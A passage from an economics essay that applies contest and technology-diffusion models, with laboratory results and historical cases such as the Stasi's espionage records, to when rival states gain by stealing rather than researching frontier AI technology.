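When s is above 1, adding one person to production raises joint output more in a state with few people in production than in a state with many. The poorer state therefore gives up more output by moving people into espionage, so it moves fewer.

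With resources of 200 and 100, m = 1 and s = 3, state 1 spends 83 on the contest and state 2 spends 59. The last unit that state 2 leaves in production adds twice as much to the total as state 1's last unit does. For a productivity gap of 2, the formula for unequal productivity gives an effort ratio of the square root of 2, or 1.41, which matches the ratio of 83 to 59. So complementarity also works through productivity, but here the productivity gap comes from the difference in resources.

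| Complementarity (s) | State 1's effort | State 2's effort | Income ratio after the contest | Income ratio with secure property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 75 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 81 | 61 | 1.32 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 83 | 59 | 1.41 | 1.26 |

The strong form of the paradox fails as soon as s rises above 1. The weak form still holds, because incomes remain less unequal than the starting resources of 2 to 1. Even as s grows without limit, the income ratio after the contest only approaches about 1.6. State 2 still spends a larger share of its resources than state 1, 59% against 41% at s = 3.

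But the weak form looks less impressive beside the last column, which gives the incomes the two sides would have if property were secure and each earned what its input added at the margin. At s = 3, state 2 would then earn nearly as much as state 1 because its input is scarce, and the contest makes the two incomes more unequal. Whether conflict helps the poorer side catch up therefore depends on whether one compares its income with its resources or with what it would have earned in peace.

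*The Distribution of Income in the Presence of Appropriative Activities* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1997) studies a more general version of this problem and finds that several kinds of improvement in a side's productivity reduce its share of income, while an increase in its initial resources raises it. Having more engineers would therefore help a state hold its own in the contest, but having better ones might not.

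Risk aversion can produce a similar result. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that the simple model gives both sides an equal chance of winning, whatever their resources, only if the inputs do not complement each other and neither side is averse to risk. If either assumption fails, the side with more resources has the better chance. Governments are probably averse to risk when the stakes are high, so exactly equal chances are best seen as a special case.

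### When the gap in effort matters instead of the ratio

All of these results use the ratio formula, in which 20 units against 10 are worth as much as 200 against 100. In the alternative that Hirshleifer proposed in 1989, only the difference counts:

p1 = 1 / (1 + e^(k × (G2 − G1)))

Here e is the constant, about 2.718, and k measures how strongly a lead in effort affects the split of the prize. With k = 0.04, the side with a 10-unit lead wins 60% of the prize, whether the efforts are 20 and 10 or 200 and 190. Under the ratio formula with m = 1, that side would win 67% in the first case and 51% in the second.

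Hirshleifer thought the ratio formula suited fights under nearly ideal conditions, with an open battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose their effect. The difference formula suits fights in which the loser has places to hide, information is poor and the winner gets tired or distracted, and espionage seems more like these fights.

The two formulas differ most when one side considers not fighting at all. Suppose two rivals compete for a fixed prize of 100 that belongs to neither, such as a third country's technology. Under the ratio formula with m = 1, each spends 25, as in the earlier example, however unequal their budgets, as long as both have at least 25. *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, a set of lecture notes, works out what happens when the poorer side has less. If it has only 16, it spends all 16 and its rival spends 24, leaving the poorer side with a net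 gain of 24 and its rival with 36.

Under the difference formula, a tiny effort against a rival that makes none wins only a tiny advantage rather than the whole prize. With k = 0.04 and neither side making any effort, one unit of effort would raise a side's share by about one percentage point. That gain is worth about 1, which only offsets the effort. Neither side therefore gains by starting a contest, so peace is an equilibrium without any agreement to enforce it, and each side keeps 50.

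If the two sides value the prize very differently, one of them may give up, as the rival did in Hirshleifer's example with prizes worth 400 and 100. When the values are closer, at least one side may have to vary its effort at random, because any fixed budget would give the other side a reason to change its own. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* shows that the model always has exactly one equilibrium, which it classifies as peace, submission, insurgency or war. It also identifies advances in weaponry as an important cause of conflict and, less often, of its end.

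The paradox still holds under the new formula. If the prize is again the two states' own output and they are equally productive, each spends R̄ − 1/k, provided both have enough resources. With resources of 200 and 100 and k = 0.01, each spends 50 and ends up with 100. If k is below 1/150, neither spends anything, and each gets half of the full 300.

The difference formula has an odd feature of its own. It splits everything equally when efforts are equal, even when both are zero, so in the last case State 2's income rises from 100 to 150 although it makes no effort to take anything. That is hard to believe, because a real trailing state that employed no spies would not receive a quarter of the leader's research.

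It also allows the more productive side to stop defending itself. In the earlier example, two states have 120 units each and state 2 is a quarter as productive. If k = 0.005, state 2 puts about 89 units into taking and state 1 puts none into defending itself. The pool is about 128, of which state 2 gets 78 and state 1 gets 50. If state 1 moved one unit from research to defending itself, it would gain only about 0.15 and lose about 0.39. A leading laboratory in that position would do best to continue its research and accept the losses from theft.

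## Laboratory tests with unequal players

The paradox of power requires the poorer side to devote a larger share of its resources to fighting than the richer side does. Economists can check whether people behave this way by giving them unequal budgets in a laboratory and paying them according to the results.

### The original test

Durham and colleagues ran the first such test, with 279 subjects in 24 sessions. Subjects played in pairs, and each divided an endowment between production and fighting. Both players' output went into a pool, which they shared according to the ratio formula. Abbink, in *Laboratory Experiments on Conflict*, counts 12 treatments. They differed in the endowments (from equal to very unequal), in decisiveness (m = 1 or m = 4), and in whether subjects kept the same partner or got a new one every round.

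Two values of m are enough to test every form of the paradox. In the basic model, the predicted outcome depends on how many times richer one player is than the other:

| Decisiveness (m) | Equal incomes (strong form) | Gap narrows but remains (weak form) | Richer player pulls ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 3 times | more than 3 times | never |
| 4 | up to 1.5 times | 1.5 to 2.2 times | 2.2 to about 235 times |

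The results broadly matched the theory. According to Abbink, the paradox held only in the treatments where the theory predicted it would. Subjects also fought more when m was 4, as predicted.

Effort was generally slightly lower than predicted but close to the Nash equilibrium. In the treatments where the theory predicted that poorer players would put everything into fighting, most of them kept something back. Abbink relays the experimenters' caution that nobody can spend more than 100% of an endowment, so any mistake in those treatments lowers the average.

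Keeping some resources in production can still greatly reduce a state's income. In the earlier example with resources of 500 and 100 and m = 4, state 2 puts all 100 units into taking and ends up with 41. If it kept 20 of those units in production while state 1's effort stayed the same, its income would drop to about 19.

Subjects cooperated more when they kept the same partner. They were also further from the equilibrium in the sixteenth round than in the experiment as a whole, and a player who fought less than predicted tended to have a partner who did the same. Durham and colleagues think that some pairs were learning to cooperate. Two rival states also face each other repeatedly, so the equilibrium of a single round may overstate how much they would spend on taking.

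The average can hide large differences between pairs, however. Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues also found that repeated play greatly reduced effort in a similar game, because some groups stopped fighting altogether, often after heavy fighting at the start.

### When production requires a minimum investment

Either player could take from the other in these experiments, but in others only one player could attack. Abbink describes one by Carter and Anderton (2001), based on a model by Grossman and Kim, in which the defender chooses its fortifications first and the attacker then decides how much to spend on attack. Attackers chose the most profitable reply 86% of the time. Depending on how effective attacks were, the theory predicted no attacks, attackers who produced nothing, or a mixture of production and attack. More than half of all observations matched the prediction exactly.

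Reddmann, Pliskin and colleagues (2024), in *Costly Peace and Wasteful Conflict*, study attackers and defenders who can both invest in production. Any investment below a threshold is wasted, and any investment at or above it earns a fixed reward. A state that can afford only half of a frontier training run is in much the same position as a player who can't reach the threshold.

If the attacker spends more on conflict than the defender, it takes everything the defender has left, including the reward from production. Otherwise both keep what they have. The contest is extremely decisive because one extra unit of spending can win everything.

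In a small example from the paper, each player starts with 4 units, the production threshold is 3, and the reward is 5. A player who stays out of the conflict invests 3, gets 5 back, and ends up with 6. A defender can spend 1 on defence and still produce, which leaves it with 5 if nobody takes them. If it spends 2 on defence, it cannot reach the threshold and ends up with only 2.

Suppose the defender produces and spends 1 on defence. An attacker who spends 2 can no longer produce, but it keeps its other 2 units and takes the defender's 5, for a total of 7, which is more than the 6 it would get from peaceful production. If the threshold were 1 and the reward 3, production would still bring a net gain of 2, but the defender could spend up to 3 on defence and still produce.

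Reddmann and colleagues calculated equilibria for a wide range of thresholds and rewards, and in these equilibria players randomize their spending. When the threshold is low enough for a defender to both produce and defend itself fully, attackers invest less in attack and defenders invest more in defence. Above that level, attackers move resources from production to attack. Defenders then have to choose between production and safety, and their expected earnings collapse.

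The researchers recruited 242 participants in Leiden and assigned 62 pairs to a version of the experiment without production and 59 pairs to a version with it. Each pair played 60 rounds, and each player received 20 units per round. The reward for production was 30, and the threshold varied at random between 9 and 17. An investment of 17 always succeeded but left 3 units for conflict, while an investment of 9 left 11 units but succeeded only about half the time.

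| Average per round | Without production: predicted | Observed | With production: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's spending on conflict | 5.0 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Defender's spending on conflict | 7.0 | 8.8 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| Attacker's investment in production | – | – | 9.0 | 12.5 |
| Defender's investment in production | – | – | 12.7 | 11.8 |
| Attacker's earnings | 20.0 | 15.8 | 33.5 | 29.9 |
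| Defender's earnings | 8.0 | 7.5 | 11.0 | 14.5 |

When the players could not produce, both spent more on conflict than the equilibrium predicts. This is common in laboratory contests over a fixed prize, where people often seem to value winning for its own sake. When they could produce, spending on conflict fell by about 40% and came close to the prediction. Subjects in Durham and colleagues' experiment could also produce, which may partly explain why they did not overspend.

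The option to produce made attacks smaller but did not clearly make them rarer. Attackers attacked in 69% of rounds without the option and 61% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. They won 30% of rounds without the option and 27% with it.

Defenders also had less freedom than attackers. For each extra unit an attacker spent on conflict, the defender spent about 0.3 more on defence in the next round and invested about 0.27 less in production. Attackers' investment in production did not depend on what defenders did. As a result, attackers reached the threshold in 68% of rounds and defenders in about 60%.

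Attackers earned about 2.1 times as much as defenders in both versions of the experiment by Reddmann and colleagues, so costly production changed relative inequality little. Reddmann and colleagues conclude that it increases inequality because the absolute gap in earnings grew from 8.4 units to 15.4. The players started with equal resources, so all of the inequality came from their roles. A player who can only defend may therefore fall behind however hard it fights, which limits the paradox to conflicts in which the poorer side can take resources from the richer side.

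The experiment does not test the theory's most interesting claim, that a higher threshold turns producers into attackers. Testing it would require a version with a low threshold, but the researchers compared costly production only with no production at all. The attackers in the experiment invested considerably more in production than predicted, so people may be slower to give up producing than the model suggests.

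### Unequal players who can bargain

In *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus* (Clarke and Sopher, 2017), 107 students at Rutgers University could try to agree on how to divide what they had produced before fighting over it. In some pairs both players had 5 units, while in others one had 7 and the other had 3. Each player divided these units between a joint fund and preparation for conflict, and the experimenters added one unit to the fund. Both players then stated how much of the fund they wanted. If their demands added up to more than the fund, each could accept the other's demand. If neither did, a lottery gave the whole fund to one of them, with chances that depended on how much each had put into preparing for conflict.

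Clarke and Sopher used the ratio formula with m = 1 in some sessions and the difference formula with k = 1 in others. The unequal pairs produced these averages:

| Formula | Player | Predicted spending on conflict | Observed | Predicted payoff | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | Poorer (3 units) | 3 | 2.12 | 2.50 | 1.69 |
| Ratio | Richer (7 units) | 3 | 4.38 | 2.50 | 2.69 |
| Difference | Poorer (3 units) | 3 | 2.22 | 1.08 | 1.26 |
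| Difference | Richer (7 units) | 4 | 4.60 | 2.92 | 2.85 |

Under the ratio formula, the poorer player should have spent all of its resources on conflict and the richer player only 43%. They actually spent 71% and 63%, so the poorer player still devoted a larger share to conflict, but only slightly. The richer player earned 1.6 times as much as the poorer one, whereas the strong form of the paradox predicts equal earnings. This result still fits the weak form, which only requires the gap to shrink, because the richer player had started with 2.3 times as much.

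The limit on spending could again explain why the poorer players spent less than predicted, but not why the richer players spent almost 50% more than predicted, since they had room to err in either direction. The richer players' overspending is a more serious problem for the theory, which relies on the richer side holding back.

Under the difference formula, one extra unit raises a player's chance of winning from 50% to 73%. The theory predicted that the richer player would pull slightly further ahead, but the ratio of payoffs stayed at about 2.3. *Decisiveness, peace, and inequality in games of conflict* (Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues, 2017) compared two other games with unequal resources. In one, the player who spent more always won, and in the other, spending more only improved the odds. Clarke and Sopher report that the first game increased inequality and the second reduced it, as Hirshleifer's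 theory would suggest.

About 40% of rounds in Clarke and Sopher's experiment ended in agreement, though the theory predicted none. That prediction depends on the rule that players could demand only whole units. With a fund of 5 and even odds, a fight is worth 2.5 to each player, so both should demand 3, and neither should settle for 2. If they could have split the fund exactly in half, each would have received the same 2.5 by agreeing. Clarke and Sopher considered generosity and dislike of risk as explanations for the agreements, but a separate test of the students' attitudes to risk showed no relation to how they bargained.

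Inequality may make agreement harder. In *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015) found that players who made their own demands were more likely to fight when their strengths were more unequal. When an outside mediator proposed the division, the balance of strength did not affect how likely they were to fight. Clarke and Sopher's results only partly fit this pattern. Under the difference formula, equal pairs avoided conflict in 51% of rounds and unequal pairs in 37%, but under the ratio formula unequal pairs avoided it slightly more often than equal pairs, in 41% of rounds against 36%.

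### Larger budgets and the intensity of conflict

The experiments so far change both a player's budget and its position relative to its rival. Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam (2019), in *The Effects of Conflict Budget on the Intensity of Conflict*, separated the two by giving every player in a group the same budget. Groups of three competed for a prize of 180 tokens in each of 25 rounds, with no option to produce. Each player had 90, 180 or 540 tokens per round, depending on the treatment, and kept whatever it did not spend. The equilibrium bid was 40 tokens in every treatment.

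Players with 90 tokens bid 46 on average, those with 180 bid 70, and those with 540 bid 46. Fighting therefore rose and then fell as budgets grew. Baik and colleagues cite an analysis of 39 earlier contest experiments that found the same pattern.

The researchers suspected that players with 540 tokens cared less about the prize because they felt rich. To check this, they gave another group 180 tokens per round plus a single payment of 360 tokens that could not be bid. Players earned the average of five rounds, so this payment was worth as much as 360 extra tokens in every round. This group's average bid was 47, close to that of players with the largest budget. Wealth therefore seems to explain the drop, although players' measured attitudes to risk did not predict their bids.

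This effect could strengthen or weaken the paradox. If the richer side is so wealthy that the prize hardly matters to it, it will spend even less than the theory predicts. If both sides are short of resources, the one with more may fight more, as Clarke and Sopher's richer players did. Baik and colleagues did not put unequal players in the same group, so their experiment does not show which effect would dominate between a rich rival and a poor one.

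### From students to states

Abbink points out that no two wars differ in only one respect, which makes it very hard to isolate the effect of one factor from historical data. In a laboratory, researchers can change decisiveness or wealth and keep everything else the same. The experiments are therefore good evidence about how people respond to the incentives in the model. Most people respond in the predicted direction, but unequal players do not reliably end up with equal incomes.

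The experiments are much weaker evidence about how large the effect would be between states. The experimenter chooses m, so experiments with students cannot reveal its value for espionage. The payments are also small. Clarke and Sopher's subjects earned a median of $14.20, and the researchers kept payments low partly to limit the influence of attitudes to risk. A government that might lose its lead in AI has far more to fear from a bad result, and risk aversion tends to favour the side with more resources.

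A student also decides alone how to divide a single budget. Reddmann and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to coalitions or democratic countries, where many people have a say. An intelligence service and a research ministry, for example, may each defend its own budget even if a different division would be better for the state.

Players in the Leiden experiment learned after every round exactly how much their partner had spent on conflict and production, whereas a state may take years to discover a theft. Without that feedback, rivals would probably find it harder to learn to cooperate.

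Results also become less predictable when the rules are looser. Abbink describes an experiment by Powell and Wilson (2008) in which groups of six could arm and attack each other at any time. Some groups achieved 71% of their potential earnings and others only 14%.

All of these games also differ from the theft of AI technology because a unit that one player wins is unavailable to the other, whereas a state whose technology is stolen still has it.

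## Stealing knowledge that the owner keeps

Suppose the leading state's best AI model is worth 200 and the trailing state's is worth 100. If the trailing state copies the better model, both states have a model worth 200. The leader loses only its exclusivity, whereas it would lose all 200 if the model could be seized like a province. Without exclusivity, it can no longer charge customers for an ability that nobody else sells, or count on its rival's armed forces lacking that ability.

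Exclusivity can be worth a lot. In *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, Kao and Tadepalli (2025) compiled 164 publicly known attempts to steal secrets from American firms, about four fifths of them on behalf of China. Within five years of a successful theft, the victim's revenue and research spending were roughly 40% below what would be expected from other firms in its industry. Failed attempts had no such effect. In one failed attempt, a technical director at the paint company Valspar downloaded trade secrets, but the authorities caught him before he could deliver them.

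Over ten years, American exports in the targeted sectors fell by 60%, but Chinese exports in those sectors showed no net gain, and world exports fell by 10%. Export figures may not capture all the benefit of theft, because a state can also use stolen technology at home or in its armed forces. Of the targeted industries, 88% make goods with both civilian and military uses, compared with 47% of all industries. The study also covers only publicly known thefts, and the most useful ones may still be secret.

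Kao and Tadepalli found the largest revenue losses in industries that spend relatively little on research. They attribute this to stolen designs going out of date sooner where technology changes quickly. By that reasoning, a single theft would do less lasting damage to a leading AI laboratory than to a paint company.

Copying also changes how the leader responds. In the common-pool model, the leader's effort both protects its own output and takes some of its rival's. A leader in AI has little to take from a trailing state, and it cannot undo a theft by stealing its own model back, so its effort goes almost entirely into defence.

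This is less true when each state is ahead in something. Suppose each has techniques worth 60 that the other lacks, and can copy half of them with 20 units of espionage. Each state gains 30, uses 20 and ends up 10 better off. Whitney and Gaisford, in *An Inquiry Into the Rationale for Economic Espionage*, find that two countries that spy on each other can both gain, because espionage transfers technology. In the basic common-pool model, by contrast, the two sides always end up with less in total when both fight.

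### Capability and rank

Some uses of AI depend only on how good a state's own models are. A model that helps doctors diagnose patients or engineers design power stations is just as useful when another country has a better one, so a state that wants AI for such purposes values capability. Other uses depend on whose model is better, as when two states' systems attack and defend the same networks. A state that wants AI mainly for these purposes values rank.

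Most governments probably value both. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models an agreement between two countries to pause AI development. Each country places one value on surviving and another on strategic control, which the two compete for. In the main example, surviving is worth 1 and full control is worth 4, but Gan notes that these numbers are not based on evidence. Another of Gan's papers, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), builds on the economics of patent races, where most of the value comes from arriving first and a copy of someone else's invention does not win a patent.

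A state that values only capability can wait instead of doing research or stealing. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that the cost of training a model to a given standard keeps falling. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. But the same improvements let the biggest spenders train even better models, so waiting does little for a state's rank. The exception is a task with a performance ceiling. Once the leader's model reads handwriting almost perfectly, it has little room to improve, and everyone else can catch up.

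A leading state still has its model after someone copies it, so if it cared only about its own capability, it would have no reason to pay for security. Spending on security makes sense only because the state values exclusivity, whether for commercial or military reasons or because it fears what the thief might do with the model.

### A single attempt at theft

A small invented example shows how a trailing state might weigh theft against research when the thief gets a copy and the owner keeps the original. The example is not a published model, and its numbers are not estimates.

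A trailing state has resources R. It puts G units into theft and the other R − G into research, which gives it a model worth R − G. The leader's model is worth A, and the leader's defence is fixed at D. Theft succeeds with probability G/(G + D), which is the ratio formula with m = 1. If it succeeds, the stolen model replaces the state's own. If it fails, the state has only what its research has produced. The expected value of its model is:

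V = G/(G + D) × A + D/(G + D) × (R − G)

This rearranges to:

V = R + G/(G + D) × (A − R − D)

The first term, R, is what the state gets if it puts everything into research. The second term is the chance of success multiplied by A − R − D. Since A − R − D does not depend on G, the state's best choice depends only on whether it is positive or negative. If D is less than A − R, theft adds to the expected value, and the state should put everything into theft to maximize its chance of success. If D is greater than A − R, it should not steal.

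With A = 200 and R = 100, the dividing line is a defence of 100:

| Units put into theft | Chance of success at D = 50 | Expected value | Chance of success at D = 120 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100 | 0% | 100 |
| 50 | 50% | 125 | 29% | 94 |
| 100 | 67% | 133 | 45% | 91 |

The state gains from every unit it moves into theft when D is 50, but loses from every unit when D is 120, even though an all-out attempt would then succeed almost half the time. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes a judgment that stolen weights would, in some cases, let a thief use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. In the example, that is not enough on its own to make theft worthwhile, because the thief also has to give up the model it could have built.

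A poorer state gives up less research when it tries to steal. With R = 50, the dividing line rises to 150, so the state should try to steal even against a defence of 120. Its chance of success is only 29%, but the attempt is worth 59 on average, compared with 50 from research. Low research productivity has the same effect. If the state still has 100 units but each produces only half as much, all-out research gives it a model worth 50, and theft is the better choice against any defence below 300. So, as in Hirshleifer's model, the poorer or less productive state has more reason to take rather than produce, although the leader now keeps its output.

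The state spends either everything or nothing on theft because the stolen model replaces its own. Research is useful only if the theft fails, so the more a state spends on theft, the less it loses by moving another unit out of research. In this example, that loss falls at exactly the same rate as the return on each extra unit of theft.

Suppose instead that the state can use both, for example because it steals training methods and applies them alongside its own. Expected value is then R − G + A × G/(G + D), and the best amount of theft is:

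G = √(A × D) − D

The best amount of theft is now 50 units against a defence of 50 and about 35 against a defence of 120, so the state does some research and some theft in both cases. Even with replacement, it would mix the two if its first researchers were more productive than its last. For instance, if x units of research produced a model worth 10 × √x, the best amount of theft would be about 82 units against the weaker defence and 57 against the stronger.

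A state that puts everything into theft against a defence of 50 has an expected value of 133, but the risk is large. It ends up with 200 two thirds of the time and with nothing otherwise. A cautious government would keep some research going as insurance, although under the simple rule it would do none.

The state's goal also matters. If it wants to keep the average gap small, the rule does not change, because theft leaves the leader's model as it was and the average gap is 200 minus V. If it only cares about catching up, it should put everything into theft even when D is 120, since theft gives it a 45% chance and research gives it none. If it only cares about being ahead, a copy doesn't help, because it can at best tie with the leader's model.

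The example holds the leader's defence, D, fixed, but a leader could choose D with the trailing state's response in mind. Suppose R is 100, A is 200, and each unit of defence uses one unit of the leader's resources. A defence of 100, or very slightly more, is enough to make the trailing state give up theft entirely. The leader should therefore choose that level if exclusivity is worth more than 100 units to it, and otherwise choose no defence. Any level between zero and 100 would be wasted, because the trailing state would still put all its resources into theft.

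*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) analyzes a much more detailed game in which the defender first commits to its testing and repair capabilities, and the attacker sees them before deciding how hard to search for a way in. A technically possible attack may not be worth the effort if the defender is likely to find the weakness first or cut off access soon afterwards. Cutting off access helps less once a thief has copied a model's full weights.

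Stronger defence does not always have the intended effect. *Economic Espionage* (Grabiszewski and Minor, 2019) shows that more counter-espionage can increase domestic research and reduce foreign theft, but it can also reduce research and increase theft. A fixed D leaves this possibility out.

### When the leader keeps moving

A stolen model starts to go out of date on the day of the theft, because the leader is already working on the next one. A state that wants to stay close to the leader has to keep stealing, keep doing research, or both.

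It helps to measure the trailing state's lag in months of the leader's progress. Say that the leader gains g months a year. The trailing state's own research adds h months a year, and copying closes the gap at a rate of δ a year, so a longer lag means faster copying. The lag then changes each year by:

g − h − δ × lag

It stops changing when this equals zero, which happens at:

lag = (g − h)/δ

The idea goes back to *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966). Nelson and Phelps wanted to explain why education helps an economy grow, and had noticed that better-educated American farmers adopted new methods sooner. In their model, a country's technology improves in proportion to its distance from the best available, and educated people speed this up. If the best technology improves by 3% a year and the adoption rate is 0.1, the best technology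 ends up 30% ahead (0.03/0.1) and stays there. The gap closes only if the best technology stops improving. Nelson and Phelps were writing about methods that anyone was free to adopt, but the arithmetic is the same for methods that a state has to steal.

A leader moving at a steady pace gains 12 months a year by definition. A trailing state whose research adds 6 months a year and whose copying rate is 1 ends up (12 − 6)/1 = 6 months behind. A state that does no research but has a copying rate of 2 also ends up 12/2 = 6 months behind.

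Doubling the rate less than doubles the share of the gap that the state closes in a year, because copying slows as the gap shrinks. If the leader stood still, a rate of 1 would close 63% of the gap in a year and a rate of 2 would close 86%. The rate can also describe occasional thefts of a whole model. For example, a rate of 2 can mean that a state steals the leader's newest model twice a year on average, at random times. If that state does no research, it is 6 months behind on average, though it is level just after each theft and may be far behind just before the next.

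The two states have the same lag in the long run, but they differ in other respects. Here both start 24 months behind:

| | Research and copying (h = 6, δ = 1) | Copying only (h = 0, δ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Lag after 1 year | 12.6 months | 8.4 months |
| Lag after 2 years | 8.4 months | 6.3 months |
| Lag in the long run | 6 months | 6 months |
| Long-run lag if the leader's pace doubles | 18 months | 12 months |
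| Lag 2 years after copying stops, starting from 6 | 18 months | 30 months |
| Time to catch up if the leader halts, starting from 6 | 8.3 months | never |

(When the leader's pace changes, the table still counts in months at the old pace.)

The state that only copies closes a wide gap sooner and copes better when the leader speeds up, because there is then more to copy. But it depends completely on the leader. It stops making progress if the leader shuts it out, and it can only approach the leader's level if the leader halts. An observer who looked only at the lag would judge the two rivals equally strong.

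### One more unit of research or of theft

The lag formula also gives a rule for the budget. If a trailing state has one more unit to spend, research would raise h by a small amount and theft would raise δ by a small amount. With the lag at (g − h)/δ, the two reduce it by:

Research: added h / δ

Theft: lag × added δ / δ

The division by δ is the same on both lines, so theft is the better use of the unit when:

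lag × added δ > added h

The left-hand side is how many more months of progress the state would copy each year, and the right-hand side is how many more it would discover for itself. If a hundred engineers could either add 1 month a year through research or raise the copying rate by 0.1, the two sides are equal at a lag of 10 months. A state 24 months behind would copy an extra 2.4 months a year, so it should assign the engineers to theft. A state 6 months behind would copy only an extra 0.6 months a year, so it should assign them to research.

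The rule applies to small changes. For a large change, the left-hand side must use the shorter lag that the state would have after expanding its theft.

Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, reach much the same rule for countries that divide educated workers between imitation and innovation. They note that the rule can put all of these workers in imitation while the country is far enough behind and all of them in innovation once it is close. This happens because they assume that each additional worker in either activity achieves as much as the first.

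Theft probably has diminishing returns, since a service will go after the easiest and most valuable targets first. Suppose a state has 100 units, research adds months in proportion to the units it gets, and T units of theft give a copying rate of 0.2 × √T. If the leader gains 12 months a year, the shortest possible lags in the long run are:

| Months a year that research would add with all 100 units | Best number of units for theft | Lag |
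|---|---|---|
| 11 | 9 | 3.3 months |
| 9 | 33 | 5.2 months |
| 8 | 50 | 5.7 months |
| 6 | 100 | 6.0 months |

A state that can nearly keep up on its own still needs a small theft programme, because without one its lag would grow by a month every year. A state whose research is half as fast as the leader's does best to give up research. More resources reduce spending on theft, as better research does. If the state in the last row had 150 units instead of 100, it would put 50 of them into theft, which is less both in absolute terms and as a share of its budget. In the basic common-pool model, by contrast, both sides spend the same amount.

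A trailing state can gain knowledge without spies, for little or nothing, from published papers, openly released models and engineers who change jobs. These sources shorten its lag, and the marginal rule implies that a shorter lag makes theft less worthwhile. A leader that stops its laboratories from publishing may therefore slow its rival down but also give it a stronger reason to steal.

The rule wrongly implies that theft keeps getting more rewarding the further a state falls behind. A state with no advanced chips and few engineers could do little with a stolen frontier model. Benhabib and Spiegel compare two equations that differ on this point. Let c be a country's rate of imitation. In the first equation, imitation adds c × (leader's level / follower's level − 1) to the follower's growth rate. In the second, it adds c × (1 − follower's level / leader's level). The two amounts are nearly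 the same when the countries are close, but if the follower is at a tenth of the leader's level, imitation adds 9c in the first equation and only 0.9c in the second.

Under the second equation, imitation adds at most c. If the leader's own innovation outpaces the follower's by more than c, the follower keeps falling further behind. Data on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995 fit the second equation better. That equation implied that a country needed an average of about 1.8 years of schooling in 1960 to catch up with the United States in productivity. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years.

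Years of schooling are a poor guide to which states can use stolen AI technology, and productivity across a whole economy covers much more than the quality of a few models. Still, the result suggests that theft is most useful to a state that is far enough behind to gain something but close enough to use what it steals.

### Why copying alone never overtakes

With h = 0, the long-run lag is g/δ. A better intelligence service raises δ and shortens the lag, but no finite δ brings it to zero while the leader is advancing, because the trailing state has less left to copy as it catches up. If it drew level, it would have nothing to copy, and the leader would move ahead again.

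A trailing state can overtake the leader only if its own research is faster than the leader's (h > g). Such a state would eventually get ahead without theft, but theft can get it there much sooner. If it starts 24 months behind and its own research advances 15 months a year against the leader's 12, it needs 8 years to catch up by research alone, but only about 2.2 years with a copying rate of 1.

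Stolen technology might itself speed up research. If a state steals an AI model that is good at AI research, its h will rise. The simple formula leaves this out, but Gan accounts for it by making each country's research more productive as its models improve, and the conclusion still holds. When the two countries are level, they have equally good models to help with research, so the follower moves ahead only if it does more research with them than the leader does. A state with more computing power than the leader could do this, so one successful theft might be enough to turn its long lag into a lead.

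The equation for the follower in *Agreements Have a Clock* has the same two parts as the lag formula:

follower's progress = own research + δ × (leader's level − follower's level)

Gan measures levels on an index of capability instead of in months. The follower's own research speeds up as its computing power grows and its models improve. The copying term covers every way knowledge reaches the follower, not only theft. Copying uses none of the follower's resources, so the paper has no budget to divide between theft and research, and it does not address whether theft is the better use of resources.

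In Gan's main scenario, the follower is 6 months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader halted. Matching those two numbers requires a copying rate of 10.6% a month, or about 1.3 a year, which means that 81% of the follower's progress at the start comes from the leader. Nobody has measured this share, and it is sensitive to the 6- and 12-month figures, which are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In a simpler version with constant research speeds and the same 12 months, a 4-month lag gives a share of 94% and an 8-month lag gives 58%.

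The calculation works because a follower that relies on copying slows down as it approaches a halted leader, while one that relies on research does not. When Gan keeps the 6-month lag and the follower's initial speed but cuts copying's share of that speed to 41%, the time to catch up falls from 12 months to 7.6. With no copying, it is 6 months. A leader considering a pause therefore has more to fear from a rival that reached its position through research than from one equally far behind that got there through theft.

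The same model gives a leader some idea of how to gain time. In the scenario where the follower catches up in 12 months, halving the rate of copying, which represents better security, extends that time to 14.9 months. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter, which represents chip restrictions, extends it to 13.5 months. The two cuts differ in size and Gan does not model what either would cost, so the figures do not show which policy is better. With constant research speeds, a 10% cut in either the rate of copying or the follower's research speed would add about 0.6 months.

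Theft may also slow the leader down, as it seems to have done to the firms that Kao and Tadepalli studied. A state that only copies, at a rate of 2, is 6 months behind a leader that gains 12 months a year. If its thefts cut the leader's revenue so much that the leader gains only 9 months a year at the old pace, the lag shrinks to 4.5 months. But the copying state's progress also falls from 12 months a year to 9, because everything it has comes from the leader. The thefts would therefore help a state that values rank but hurt one that values capability.

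## What East Germany and the Soviet Union gained from stolen technology

According to the lag formula, theft benefits a trailing state if it speeds the state up by more than the research it gives up would have. East Germany is the best place to measure both effects because the Stasi, its Ministry for State Security, kept a detailed log of the technical information that its informants in the West sent home. By luck, the log survived the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989.

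In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) matched these records with the productivity of East and West German industry and found that espionage narrowed the productivity gap between the two. In an earlier version of the study (2017), they also found that espionage reduced East Germany's own inventive activity.

### The Stasi's records

The database lists 189,725 items that the Stasi received between 1968 and 1989, mostly documents but also some physical objects. Stasi staff recorded each item's date, its source and a few keywords. Glitz and Meyersson used the most common keywords to assign about 80% of the items to at least one of 16 industrial sectors. Computers, electronics and office machines accounted for about 100,000 items, three times as many as chemicals, the next most targeted sector.

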